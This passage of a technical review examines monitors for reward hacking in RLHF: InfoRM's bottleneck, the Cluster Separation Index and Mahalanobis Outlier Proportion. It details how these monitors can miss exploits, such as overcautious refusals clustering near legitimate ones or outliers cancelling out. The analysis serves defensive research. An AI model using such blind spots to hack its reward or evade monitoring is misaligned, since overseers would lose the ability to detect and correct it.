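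The penalty on a coordinate is zero when it contains only standard noise. Moving its mean to 3 adds 36 times as much penalty as moving it to 0.5, and reducing the noise also increases the penalty. The encoder therefore moves a response away from the origin only as far as this improves the ranking.

The loss also implies a limit on the total. A model that ignored the text and gave every response the same reward would have a ranking loss of 0.69 and a penalty of zero. A trained model is worth having only if its total loss is lower, so at $\beta = 0.1$ its average KL divergence must be below 6.9 nats per pair, or about 3.5 nats (5 bits) per response. That has to cover all 128 coordinates. A typical response in the preference data cannot even afford a mean of 3 in a single coordinate, which would cost 4.5 nats. Ordinary responses therefore crowd together near the origin. (The calculation assumes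 that the code adds up the KL divergence over coordinates, as the formula does.)

This explains why the reference cloud is compact, but not why responses that exploit the reward model would fall outside it. The penalty applies only to responses in the preference data, so a very different response could land far from the origin, but the loss doesn't ensure it. We can still expect some movement because the reward depends only on $s$. If the policy's responses score far above every SFT response, their latent representations must differ from all of the SFT ones. This would also be true of responses that scored highly because they were excellent.

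The monitor's distances also depend on whether it includes the noise in the latent representation. Miao and colleagues define the representation with noise but omit it from their formulas for the monitor, without explaining whether they set it to zero. Suppose an irrelevant feature shifts the mean of one coordinate by only about 0.02 between SFT responses, and the policy shifts it by 0.2. The policy's shift is a fifth of a standard deviation if noise of spread 1 is included, but 10 standard deviations if the monitor uses only the means. Using only the means can therefore magnify irrelevant features that the bottleneck had shrunk. Including the noise avoids this, but then the same response gets a slightly different distance each time. A developer could avoid both problems by using the means for the positions and adding the average noise variance to the covariance matrix. This follows from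 the formulas but still needs an experimental test.

### The comparison with a standard reward model

The argument for monitoring with InfoRM rather than a standard reward model depends on one comparison. In 2024, Miao and colleagues plotted responses from before and after reinforcement learning in the latent spaces of both models and marked those that GPT-4 had judged overoptimised. The outliers in InfoRM's space matched the marked responses, while the responses in the standard model's space were more scattered and some groups of outliers were not overoptimised. In 2025, Miao and colleagues presented the same comparison and concluded that the pattern is unique to InfoRM.

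This evidence is thin. It consists of two-dimensional plots, with circles around the regions where outliers and overoptimised responses failed to match. It doesn't include a count of how many outliers were overoptimised in each space or a comparison of distances. Most of the similar plots in the two papers use t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours close on a flat map but can greatly distort the distances between groups.

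Neither paper specifies which reward model was used to train the policy in this comparison. If it was the standard one, optimisation put direct pressure on its latent space but not on InfoRM's. The plots would then show the combined effect of the bottleneck and of monitoring with a reward model that the policy was not trained against.

The difference may also come from the width of the latent space rather than the penalty. Suppose that the SFT representations are normally distributed and that an exploit shifts a response's representation by 10 standard deviations along one direction. In 128 dimensions, its Mahalanobis distance is about 15.1, compared with 11.3 for an ordinary response. In 4,096 dimensions, it is about 64.8, compared with 64.0. Ordinary distances have a standard deviation of about 0.7 in both spaces, so the exploit is easy to detect in 128 dimensions but hard to distinguish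 from an ordinary response in 4,096. Any layer that kept only 128 directions, including the one the exploit moves along, would have this advantage.

One of the 2024 results supports this explanation. Overoptimised responses appeared as outliers at every setting that Miao and colleagues plotted, including $\beta = 0.001$, where the penalty per unit of information is a hundredth of that at the recommended setting. If exploits stood out because of strong compression, the pattern should have weakened there. This evidence also consists only of plots from a single dataset. The comparison lacks a reward model with the same narrow layer and $\beta$ set to zero, which would be a more decisive test.

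Earlier results from Zhang and colleagues also conflict with the claim that the signal is unique to InfoRM. Their distance measure tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward in a standard reward model. They calculated it in the full latent space, which can show a pattern that a two-dimensional plot hides. Together, the results suggest that a bottleneck may make exploits easier to see, but not that it is necessary for seeing them.

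### Accuracy on preference benchmarks

A monitor that also has to provide the reward should not rank responses worse than a standard reward model. Miao and colleagues compared the two on four backbones. The table gives the percentage of preferences predicted correctly, first by the standard model and then by InfoRM:

| Backbone | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | HelpSteer | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless |
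|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9 → 68.7 | 62.1 → 63.3 | 40.6 → 46.9 | 57.6 → 60.2 | 73.6 → 73.7 | 72.3 → 72.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9 → 71.2 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 59.8 → 62.7 | 73.4 → 73.6 | 70.3 → 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 → 72.1 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 60.3 → 61.1 | 73.7 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 66.2 | 53.9 → 54.5 | 59.7 → 62.3 | 74.7 → 74.4 | 73.6 → 73.2 |

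The two Anthropic benchmarks come from the same source as the training data, and on them the bottleneck made little difference apart from one gain of 2.4 points. On the other four benchmarks, InfoRM did better every time, by 2 points on average. We would expect this pattern if the bottleneck removed features that predict preferences only in the training data. But the gains are modest, and the largest are on the oldest backbone.

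Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in an independent test, reported in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They used InfoRM, with 128 dimensions and $\beta = 0.1$, as a baseline for their own reward model. Their dialogue experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and the same kinds of training data as Miao and colleagues. Averaged over three runs, InfoRM scored 59.8% on benchmarks from outside the training data, compared with 59.7% for the standard model. InfoRM was 3.4 points better on TruthfulQA but 3.8 points worse on SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit.

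Yang and colleagues also tested directly whether InfoRM ignores a spurious feature. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each, so it no longer indicated which response was preferred. The standard model's accuracy on Anthropic's test data was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, and InfoRM's was 4.0 points lower.

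This result supports InfoRM, but InfoRM's objective does not explain the result. When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, that response was preferred 94% of the time. Like length, the phrase helped predict the label, so a bottleneck should have kept it.

InfoRM may still be a better reward for dialogue than we would expect from these accuracy figures. Yang and colleagues used Alibaba's large model Qwen3-Max to compare a policy trained against their own reward model with policies trained against each baseline. On Anthropic's test prompts, their policy beat the standard model's policy in 54.8% of comparisons but InfoRM's in only 45.5%.

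### What compression may discard

A bottleneck should discard much of the information about the prompt, since both responses in a pair have the same prompt. This would help a monitor, because variation between prompts widens the reference cloud.

For the same reason, a bottleneck may discard features that matter. A feature that is the same in both responses of nearly every pair can't predict the label, however important it is. For example, if every response in the preference data is complete, completeness carries no information about preferences, so the encoder doesn't need to represent it. If the policy later starts to leave its answers unfinished, their latent representations may lie among those of complete answers, where no measure of distance could pick them out.

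Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiment may be an example. The initial model answered 66.9% of problems correctly on two benchmarks. Reinforcement learning against a standard reward model raised this to 67.8%, but training against InfoRM lowered it to 48.0%. The policy increasingly stopped before giving a final answer in the required format, so the automatic grader often found no answer to mark. Each pair in the preference data contrasted a correct solution with an incorrect one. If both were usually complete, InfoRM would have learned little from the data about unfinished solutions.

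Other explanations are possible. The baseline reward models, including InfoRM, gave lower rewards to longer solutions, so cutting a solution short may have raised its reward. In that case, the bottleneck had kept a length bias it was supposed to remove. Yang and colleagues also used the settings Miao and colleagues had recommended for dialogue, and a smaller $\beta$ might have worked better for mathematics.

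A developer can look for such blind spots before reinforcement learning begins by damaging ordinary SFT responses in known ways, such as cutting off the ending or repeating a paragraph, and measuring how far their latent representations move. If a kind of damage barely moves the representations, the monitor will probably miss a policy that learns to produce responses with that flaw.

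## Scoring outliers by clustering: the Cluster Separation Index

Inspecting a scatter plot at every checkpoint of a training run is impractical, so monitoring needs a single number that rises when outliers appear. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a first index in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling*, the preprint that became the InfoRM paper. They had seen one group of the policy's responses separate from the rest in some cases, and all of the responses move away from the SFT responses together in others. Their index therefore added the distances from the policy's smaller clusters to its largest cluster and the distance from that largest cluster to the SFT model's largest cluster.

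That index could be high even for an unchanged policy. SFT responses may form separate groups, such as refusals and ordinary answers, and the index would count the gap between the groups as a deviation. In the published paper, Miao and colleagues replaced it with the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), which measures how far each cluster of the policy's responses is from the nearest SFT response. An unchanged policy's refusals lie close to the SFT model's refusals, so they add little to CSI.

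### Calculating the index

CSI compares two sets of responses to test prompts, one from the policy and one from the SFT model. InfoRM converts both sets into latent representations. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Group the policy's representations into clusters $C_1, C_2, \dots$
2. Average the representations in each cluster to get its centroid $c_k$.
3. Find the distance $d_k$ from each centroid to the nearest SFT response.
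4. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of SFT representations and $|C_k|$ is the number of responses in cluster $k$, then

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{s \in C_k} s, \qquad d_k = \min_{s' \in \mathcal{S}} \|c_k - s'\|, \qquad \mathrm{CSI} = \sum_k |C_k|\, d_k$$

The clustering method is DBSCAN, which dates from 1996. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least the minimum number of points lie within the radius around it. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, so a chain of core points can place distant points in one cluster. Any other point joins a cluster if it lies within the radius of one of that cluster's core points. DBSCAN labels the remaining points as noise.

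One advantage of DBSCAN for this task is that, unlike many clustering methods, it doesn't need the number of clusters specified in advance. This is useful because nobody knows beforehand how many exploits a policy will find.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, which form one cluster whose centroid is 0.2 from the nearest SFT response. CSI is then 1,000 × 0.2 = 200. If 100 of the responses later form a separate cluster at a distance of 8, CSI rises to 900 × 0.2 + 100 × 8 = 980, and those 100 responses account for more than four-fifths of it.

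### The jump between steps 600 and 700

Miao and colleagues tracked CSI during two training runs, one against a standard reward model and one against InfoRM. They computed it on responses to prompts from Anthropic-Helpful, the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 with the standard reward model and stayed high for the rest of the run, but it stayed low throughout with InfoRM. The preprint's earlier index had behaved similarly in runs with a much weaker bottleneck, rising by about 500% between steps 1,000 and 1,200 under the standard reward model.

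The final policies differed in quality in the direction CSI would suggest. On Anthropic-Helpful, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's response in 54.5% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 12.0%, with ties in the rest. But this compares only the final policies, so it doesn't establish that quality began to fall at around step 600, which a trainer would need to know. The plots of latent representations show outliers appearing at the time of the jump, but this only confirms that CSI responds to outliers, as it was designed to do.

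The low curve under InfoRM also does not show that CSI can recognise a policy that has changed a lot and remained good, because a policy that had moved less from the SFT model would also have a low index. However, the InfoRM policy was under direct pressure to move in the latent space where the index measured it, and the standard policy was not, which counts in the method's favour.

The jump could be abrupt partly because of the clustering. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 responses drift away gradually. While DBSCAN can still link them to the rest, all the responses form one cluster, whose centroid moves only a tenth as far as the drifting group, so the index may stay near 200. If the group becomes a separate cluster at a distance of 3, the index jumps to 900 × 0.2 + 100 × 3 = 480, although no response has moved suddenly. The stopping rule that Miao and colleagues propose detects such jumps,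 so it might depend on DBSCAN's radius as much as on the policy's behaviour.

### A number without a fixed scale

A CSI of 980 can't be interpreted without knowing the number of responses, because 2,000 responses in the same proportions would give 1,960. Dividing by the number of responses gives the average distance, which is 0.98 in both cases. But the index and the average would also be the same if all 1,000 responses had moved slightly, to a distance of 0.98. A developer would want to react differently to a mild drift of every response than to a severe change in a tenth of them, so a monitor should report the size and distance of each cluster as well as the total.

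The latent space has no fixed unit of length either. This affects another use that Miao and colleagues suggest for CSI, choosing InfoRM's settings without a gold reward. Among policies trained against InfoRM at different settings, CSI was lowest at the setting GPT-4 had judged best, with 128 dimensions and a bottleneck weight of $\beta = 0.1$. But the penalty on a latent mean is proportional to $\beta$ and to the square of the mean's distance from the origin, so a mean can be ten times as far out at $\beta = 0.001$ as at $\beta = 0.1$ for the same penalty. If Miao and colleagues measured each policy in the latent space of its own reward model, CSI would tend to be lower at $\beta = 0.1$ simply because distances in that space were smaller overall. The result for dimension is harder to explain this way, since distances usually grow with the number of dimensions.

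CSI would also usually be above zero for a policy that had not changed from the SFT model. If both models sampled their responses at random, the responses would not match exactly, and a cluster's centroid would rarely coincide with any single response. A developer can measure this normal level by generating a second set of SFT responses to the same prompts and treating them as the policy's. Repeating this with several sets would show how much the index varies by chance. The developer could then set a threshold for unusual change, but it would not indicate how much a policy can change before its quality falls.

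### Outliers that the index misses

The Euclidean (straight-line) distance in the formula treats all directions alike, so it cannot separate the full answer from the effusive ending in the earlier two-feature example. In their 2025 paper, Miao and colleagues tested Euclidean distance on single responses in InfoRM's latent space, using Llama2-7B and the AlpacaFarm dataset. The distances of overoptimised and normal responses overlapped heavily. This suggests that Euclidean distance discards much of the signal, though it isn't a direct test of CSI, which averages responses within a cluster before measuring the distance. The 2025 paper uses Mahalanobis distance instead.

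Other outliers disappear because of how the index treats clusters and neighbours. All the cases below start from the same example, in which a healthy set of 1,000 responses has a CSI of 200:

| Policy's responses | CSI |
|---|---|
| 100 form a cluster at distance 8 | 980 |
| The same, but one SFT response happens to lie 0.5 from that cluster's centroid | 230 |
| 50 isolated responses lie 8 away on one side and 50 on the opposite side | about 200 |

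In the second case, a single SFT response hides a cluster of 100 from CSI. Outlying SFT responses like this are plausible because an SFT model occasionally repeats itself or refuses a harmless request, and a larger reference set will contain more of them. Overcautious refusal is one of the three faults that Miao and colleagues told GPT-4 to look for when identifying overoptimised responses, along with severe repetition and straying from the question. The SFT model also correctly refuses dangerous requests. If InfoRM represents all refusals similarly, a policy that starts refusing harmless requests will produce a cluster very close to the SFT refusals, and CSI will hardly change.

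Measuring the distance to the tenth-nearest SFT response instead of the nearest would prevent one stray SFT response from hiding a cluster. It would not help with refusals if the SFT model had written many of them. In that case, a monitor would also have to compare the number of policy and SFT responses in each region.

The third case comes from the pseudocode, which calculates a centroid for every label that DBSCAN assigns. The code follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a standard Python library, in which all noise points have the label −1. It does not skip this label, so it treats the noise points as one cluster even though they may have nothing in common. When they lie on opposite sides of the SFT responses, their centroid can fall in the middle, where the distance is small. The index therefore works worst on isolated outliers, such as those from a policy that breaks down differently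 on each prompt.

A similar problem can occur with real clusters. DBSCAN can find clusters of any shape, including rings and crescents, whose centroids may lie outside them. If the policy's responses formed a ring around the SFT responses, the ring's centroid would be among the SFT responses and the index would be low.

Measuring each response's distance to the nearest SFT responses would avoid these cancellations. In the third case, the total would be 900 times the typical distance of an ordinary response, plus 100 distances of about 8. Clustering would still be useful afterwards for sorting the outliers into groups, so that a developer could read a few examples from each.

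### Full or reduced coordinates

The pseudocode takes the "coordinates" of responses in InfoRM's latent space as input, but does not specify whether these are all 128 numbers or the two coordinates from a plot. The index would behave very differently in the two cases.

In the full space, with the random noise that InfoRM adds during training included, ordinary representations are close to a standard normal distribution in 128 dimensions, and each one is about 11.3 from the mean. The centroid of a healthy policy's responses is an average, so it lies near the mean, where there are hardly any individual responses. With 1,000 SFT responses, the nearest one is typically about 9.1 from the centroid. A healthy policy would therefore have a CSI of about 9,100.

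Now suppose that 100 of the policy's 1,000 responses shift by 8 units along one direction. The nearest SFT response to their centroid is about 11.3 away, so even with perfect clustering the index rises only 2%, to about 9,320. This large shift adds little to the distance because it is nearly at right angles to the gap that already separated the centroid from each SFT response.

DBSCAN would also work poorly on these data. Two ordinary representations are typically 16 apart, and nearly always between 13 and 19. With a radius of 10, DBSCAN would label every response as noise, and with a radius of 20 it would put nearly all of them in one cluster, including the group that had shifted by 8. The pseudocode calls DBSCAN without any settings, and scikit-learn's default radius is 0.5. At that radius, all the responses would again be noise, and the index would reduce to the distance from their average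 to the nearest SFT response, multiplied by 1,000. Miao and colleagues probably used other settings, but a developer who wants to reproduce the index has to guess them.

Both problems would be smaller without the noise, because the latent means of ordinary responses lie much closer together than noisy samples do. The jump that Miao and colleagues observed is therefore easier to explain if they used the means alone or reduced coordinates, although a very large shift could produce it in the full noisy space.

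Computing CSI from reduced coordinates would cause other problems. Most of the two papers' plots use t-SNE, which distorts the distances between groups, and CSI depends on those distances. If each checkpoint had its own t-SNE map, the maps would also differ in scale and arrangement, and part of any change in CSI could come from those differences. A single map for all the checkpoints would avoid this, but it couldn't be made until the run had finished. In 2025, Miao and colleagues described t-SNE as unsuitable for efficient monitoring during training because it requires reducing all the representations first.

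A developer who wants fewer dimensions could fit a linear projection to the SFT responses once and apply it to every checkpoint. This would keep the scale constant, but the projection might remove the direction in which an exploit moves responses, particularly if SFT responses vary little in that direction.

### Delay and cost

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that CSI reacts with some delay and that calculating it requires running the models on test data. Some delay is inevitable because CSI adds up a whole sample, so an exploit has to spread before the index rises clearly. When only 10 of the 1,000 responses in the example have moved to a distance of 8, CSI is 278 instead of 200, an increase that may not stand out from the variation between healthy checkpoints. DBSCAN can add to the delay by keeping a drifting group in the main cluster.

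The SFT responses only have to be generated once, but each check needs new responses from the policy. Miao and colleagues used a batch size of 64 in their main experiments. If the policy writes one batch of responses per training step, a check on 1,000 test prompts requires about as many responses as 16 steps of training. Checking every 20 steps would nearly double the amount of text the policy generates over the run, and InfoRM would also have to process all of it.

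If InfoRM is supplying the reward, a monitor could reuse the responses the policy writes during training with almost no extra computation. But a single batch of 64 is too small to reveal a rare exploit, and pooling 16 batches would mix responses from 16 successive versions of the policy, so a new exploit would take longer to detect. The prompts would also change from one pool to the next, so the SFT reference set would have to cover all of them, or a change of topic could look like a change in the policy.

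## Scoring outliers by Mahalanobis distance

In 2025, Miao and colleagues introduced a measure that scores each response separately instead of clustering them. It computes the response's Mahalanobis distance from the SFT distribution, then the probability that an ordinary SFT response would lie at least that far out. Because the score is a probability, it has a fixed scale, which CSI lacked.

The approach comes from out-of-distribution detection, the study of how to recognise inputs unlike a network's training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied it to neural classifiers by fitting a normal distribution to the features of each class and measuring an input's distance from the nearest class mean. Researchers have since found several ways such scores fail, most of which could also affect a reward model.

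### From distance to MOP

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the SFT and policy responses through InfoRM to get their latent representations.
2. Estimate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the SFT representations, and calculate each policy response's squared distance, $D_i^2 = (s_i-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s_i-\mu)$.
3. Convert each squared distance into a p-value, $p_i = P(\chi^2_d \ge D_i^2)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.
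4. Report the share of the policy's $N$ responses with a p-value below 0.01:

$$\mathrm{MOP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\,[\,p_i < 0.01\,]$$

The third step assumes that SFT representations follow a normal distribution. If they do, dividing by the spread in each direction makes $D^2$ a sum of $d$ independent squared standard normal variables. Such a sum follows the chi-squared distribution $\chi^2_d$, which has mean $d$ and variance $2d$.

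Miao and colleagues expand MOP as "Mahalanobis Outlier Probability" in their abstract and "Mahalanobis Outlier Proportion" in the procedure. "Proportion" is more accurate because MOP is a share of responses. The probability that a response with a p-value of 0.01 is overoptimised depends partly on how common overoptimised responses are, so it is not necessarily 99%.

Scoring responses individually makes small samples more useful than they are for CSI. In a batch of 64 responses from an unchanged policy, the chance that four or more have p-values below 0.01 is about 0.4%, if those values are accurate. The extra computation is negligible, because a developer can calculate $\mu$ and $\Sigma^{-1}$ once and reuse them.

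### An example in two dimensions

Suppose SFT representations have two independent coordinates with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.25. In two dimensions, the p-value for a Mahalanobis distance $D$ is $e^{-D^2/2}$.

| | Response at (4, 0) | Response at (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 4 | 2 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 16 / 4 = 4 | 4 / 0.25 = 16 |
| p-value | 0.135 | 0.0003 |
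| Counts towards MOP | No | Yes |

The nearer response is the outlier because it is four standard deviations out, compared with two for the first.

### Comparison with Euclidean and cosine distance

In the test described earlier, Miao and colleagues compared Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis and cosine distance. The overoptimised responses overlapped with the others on Euclidean distance but formed a separate group on Mahalanobis distance. Cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, was close to zero for nearly all responses, so it could not separate the two groups.

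The comparison consists of histograms for a single model and dataset, without error rates, but the differences are large. InfoRM's training pushes the representations towards a standard normal distribution, in which Mahalanobis distance would be almost the same as Euclidean distance from the mean. The large difference between the two suggests that the spread of the representations varied greatly between directions.

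The cosine result also suggests that the vectors were not centred on the origin. If they had been, they would have pointed in all directions, but they must have pointed in nearly the same direction. One possible explanation is that Miao and colleagues left out the random noise that InfoRM adds in training. Without that noise, a small offset shared by all responses could be larger than the differences between them. Another possible explanation is an extra mapping that they applied to the representations, described below.

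### The effect of dimension

In 128 dimensions, ordinary responses have an average squared distance of 128, and the 1% threshold is about 168. An exploit that shifts responses by $\delta$ standard deviations along one direction adds $\delta^2$ to their average squared distance. For MOP to count half of the shifted responses as outliers, the exploit has to add about 40, which takes a shift of 6.4 standard deviations.

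| Dimensions | Average squared distance | 1% threshold | Shift needed to flag half (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 32 | 4.1 |
| 128 | 128 | 168 | 6.4 |
| 256 | 256 | 312 | 7.5 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,310 | 14.6 |

A threshold on the Mahalanobis distance would flag a shift of 3 standard deviations about 55% of the time in two dimensions but only 4% of the time in 128, because the other 127 coordinates add random variation that hides it.

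*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. The outliers lay 8 standard deviations from the normal data along one dimension and were identical to it in all the others. The paper measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so guessing would give 50%. Mahalanobis distance achieved only 83%, although the one informative dimension separated the groups almost perfectly. By calculation, it would achieve about 99% with the same outliers in 128 dimensions, which supports the earlier point that a narrow latent space helps by itself.

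The squared distance sums changes in all directions, so many small changes can add up to as much as one large change. Shifting each of 128 coordinates by 0.57 standard deviations has the same effect as shifting a single coordinate by 6.4. MOP would also flag half of the responses if their mean stayed the same but their spread grew by 15% in every direction. A general change of style could easily produce either pattern without loss of quality.

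Dimension also affects the shape of the MOP curve. If every response drifted outwards along one direction by 1 standard deviation per 100 training steps, MOP in 128 dimensions would be 4% at step 300, 21% at step 500 and 86% at step 800. In the runs of Miao and colleagues, MOP stayed low early on and then rose sharply. A steady drift past a fixed threshold looks much the same, so such a rise doesn't have to mean that the policy changed suddenly. Plotting the median distance alongside MOP would distinguish a steady drift from a sudden change. It would also show how far out the flagged responses are, which MOP doesn't measure.

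### Calibration on held-out responses

An unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1%, since 1% of ordinary responses fall below the cutoff by definition. In a sample of 1,000 responses, sampling variation would usually put it between 0.4% and 1.6%. A developer can check this baseline before reinforcement learning starts by calculating MOP on SFT responses.

These must not be the responses used to estimate the mean and covariance. The estimated covariance adapts to its own sample, so the average squared distance in that sample is almost exactly $d$ however unusual the data are. New responses lie further out, because the estimate makes some directions look tighter than they are, and inverting the matrix magnifies those errors. The effect is large even when the data are perfectly normal. In 128 dimensions, the chi-squared test gives these results:

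| SFT responses used for the estimate | Share of new SFT responses flagged |
|---|---|
| 500 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% |

A developer who used 1,000 responses and expected a floor of 1% would therefore see a MOP of 14% before the policy had changed. For normal data, replacing the chi-squared distribution with a rescaled F distribution corrects this exactly. With 1,000 responses, the correction raises the 1% threshold from 168 to about 197.

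Some published results on sample size look more reassuring. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) used Mahalanobis distance on 768 features from RoBERTa, a language model, to detect requests that a chatbot was not built to handle. The AUROC rose from 85% when the covariance was estimated from 60 examples to 99% with 30,000, and most of the gain came from the first 400.

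But AUROC measures only how often outliers rank above ordinary inputs. If a poor covariance estimate doubles every distance, the ranking stays the same, but a fixed threshold such as MOP's no longer works. In one of Talur and colleagues' tests, 1,500 examples were enough for an AUROC of 96%. With normally distributed data in 768 dimensions and a covariance estimated from 1,500 examples, however, the chi-squared test would flag almost every ordinary input.

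The safest solution is to set the threshold from a second set of SFT responses to the same prompts, as with CSI. A developer can estimate the mean and covariance from the first set, then choose the distance that only 1% of the second set exceeds. This threshold works whether or not the representations are normally distributed, and it accounts for errors in the estimated covariance. Those errors still reduce sensitivity, so a larger reference set remains useful.

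### Near-constant coordinates and shrinkage

The bottleneck favours leaving many of InfoRM's 128 latent coordinates almost unused. If the monitor uses only the latent means, without the noise added in training, tiny changes in these coordinates can produce huge Mahalanobis distances.

Rounding can make this worse. Miao and colleagues trained their models partly in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. A coordinate that varies by less than that may be recorded as the same value for every SFT response, and then the covariance matrix has no inverse. If all but a few responses share a value, a single rounding step could make a harmless response look extreme. Developers should therefore calculate the representations in higher precision where possible, and drop near-constant directions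 or set a minimum variance for them.

Shrinkage is a more systematic remedy. It mixes the estimated covariance with a matrix that has the same average variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-a)\,\Sigma + a\,\bar{v}\,I$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average of the variances, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $a$ sets the amount of shrinkage. With only five examples of each type of request, Talur and colleagues raised AUROC from 85% to 94% on one dataset by setting $a = 0.1$. Ignoring all correlations between features worked almost as well. With 1,500 examples, shrinkage no longer helped.

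Shrinkage can hide outliers. In the two-dimensional example, $a = 0.1$ changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to about 3.81 and 0.44. The squared distance of the response at (0, 2) falls from 16 to 9.1, just below the 1% threshold of 9.2, so MOP no longer counts it. Shrinkage reduces sensitivity most in the directions where SFT responses vary least, which are also where the reward model's weights may be most uncertain, according to the pessimism argument. A small sample gives the least reliable variance estimates in these directions, so collecting more SFT responses is better than shrinking heavily. After shrinkage, the squared distances cannot be expected to follow a chi-squared distribution, which is another reason to set the threshold on held-out responses.

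### When the representations are not normal

Even with unlimited data, the chi-squared test would be wrong if SFT representations were not normally distributed. In high dimensions, a departure from normality too small to notice in any one coordinate can matter a great deal. Suppose that half of SFT responses have a spread 10% below some typical value in every direction, and the other half 10% above it. A histogram of any single coordinate would look normal, but about 11% of ordinary responses would fall below the 1% cutoff. Long and short responses might differ in this way.

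Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found departures of this kind in image classifiers. The lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than a normal distribution allows, and Mahalanobis scores tended to rise with length whether or not the image was an outlier. To correct this, they divided each feature vector by its length before fitting the distribution. Across 44 models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of images that were not outliers, the average share of outliers wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The few models that did not benefit included some whose features were already close to normally distributed. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes both the original and the normalised score among the detectors it compares.

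The correction may not suit InfoRM, because it discards a response's distance from the origin. InfoRM's training penalises that distance, so the distance alone may be informative. The correction seems better suited to a standard reward model's hidden state, which has no such penalty.

Müller and Hein's results also show that any test that flags only large distances can miss outliers. Plain, nearly uniform images produced weak features and often passed as normal, although they were nothing like the training photographs. On one model, the ordinary Mahalanobis score failed 14 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, while the normalised score failed none. An empty or highly repetitive response might also produce weak features and land near the SFT mean. MOP would then score it as exceptionally normal, even though in 128 dimensions hardly any real responses lie near the mean when the noise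 is included. Flagging unusually small distances as well would catch this, as would checking whether the policy's responses have become less varied.

MOP also has a problem if SFT responses form separate groups. *Rainproof* (2022) identifies this as the main drawback of Mahalanobis distance for text generation. In its translation examples, the features formed more than one cluster, and a single mean described them badly. If two equal groups were centred at −5 and +5 along one direction, each with a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation would be 5.1. A response at 0 would be 5 within-group standard deviations from the centre of either group, but exactly on the overall mean. A response at 10 would be just as far from the nearest group's centre but only 2 overall standard deviations from the mean, so MOP would miss an exploit at either point.

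Such groups are likely in Miao and colleagues' experiments, because about half the training prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which includes many requests that a model should refuse. A developer could fit a separate distribution to each group and use the smallest distance, as the 2018 method does with classes. The smallest of several distances doesn't follow a chi-squared distribution, so the threshold would again need to be set using held-out data.

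### Two steps in the footnotes

Miao and colleagues mention two further steps only in footnotes, and both could change the p-values.

The first is a "locality-preserving mapping", which they apply to the representations so that overoptimised responses stand out more. Such a mapping is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. The footnote doesn't specify the method or the number of dimensions it produces, and the effect on the test depends on both. A linear mapping fitted once to SFT responses would do little harm, because normally distributed data would stay normally distributed and the chi-squared test would still work with the new number of dimensions. If that number were small, the mapping could even make the test more sensitive, provided it kept the direction in which the exploit moved.

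A nonlinear mapping could give the SFT cloud almost any shape, and the chi-squared distribution would no longer apply. Fitting the mapping to SFT and policy responses together would be worse, because the reference cloud would then depend on the policy being assessed, and the mapping might exaggerate any gap between the two sets. A different mapping at each checkpoint would also make the MOP values hard to compare.

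The other step keeps only samples within a high-probability ellipsoid, to bring the SFT data closer to a normal distribution. Without this filter, if 1% of SFT responses were broken and lay 30 standard deviations out along some direction, they would triple the estimated spread in that direction, and an exploit would have to move three times as far to be flagged.

But the filter can also remove ordinary responses. If the data are normally distributed, this has little effect. Cutting the outermost 5% in 128 dimensions raises the share of new SFT responses flagged from 1% to about 1.4%. The danger is greater when the data contain small groups. Suppose refusals make up 5% of SFT responses and lie far from the rest. The filter might remove them all, and MOP would then flag every refusal, including correct ones. Even for an unchanged policy, MOP would be about 6%, and it would rise with the share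 of dangerous requests in the test prompts.

A developer can keep the benefit of both steps by fitting the mapping and the filtered covariance to one set of SFT responses and setting the threshold on a second, unfiltered set. A large rise in the published MOP values within a run is still evidence of change if the mapping and the filter stayed the same, but a value of 20% doesn't necessarily mean that 20% of responses are outside the normal range.

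### Subtracting irrelevant variation

Ren and colleagues proposed a remedy for the problem of uninformative dimensions. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the squared distance from a broader background distribution:

$$D_{\text{rel}}^2(s) = D^2(s) - D_0^2(s)$$

The two terms cancel in any dimension where the two distributions are the same. This raised AUROC from 83% to 100% in the 1,024-dimensional simulation, and from 75% to 81% on a harder real task, telling apart two similar collections of small photographs.

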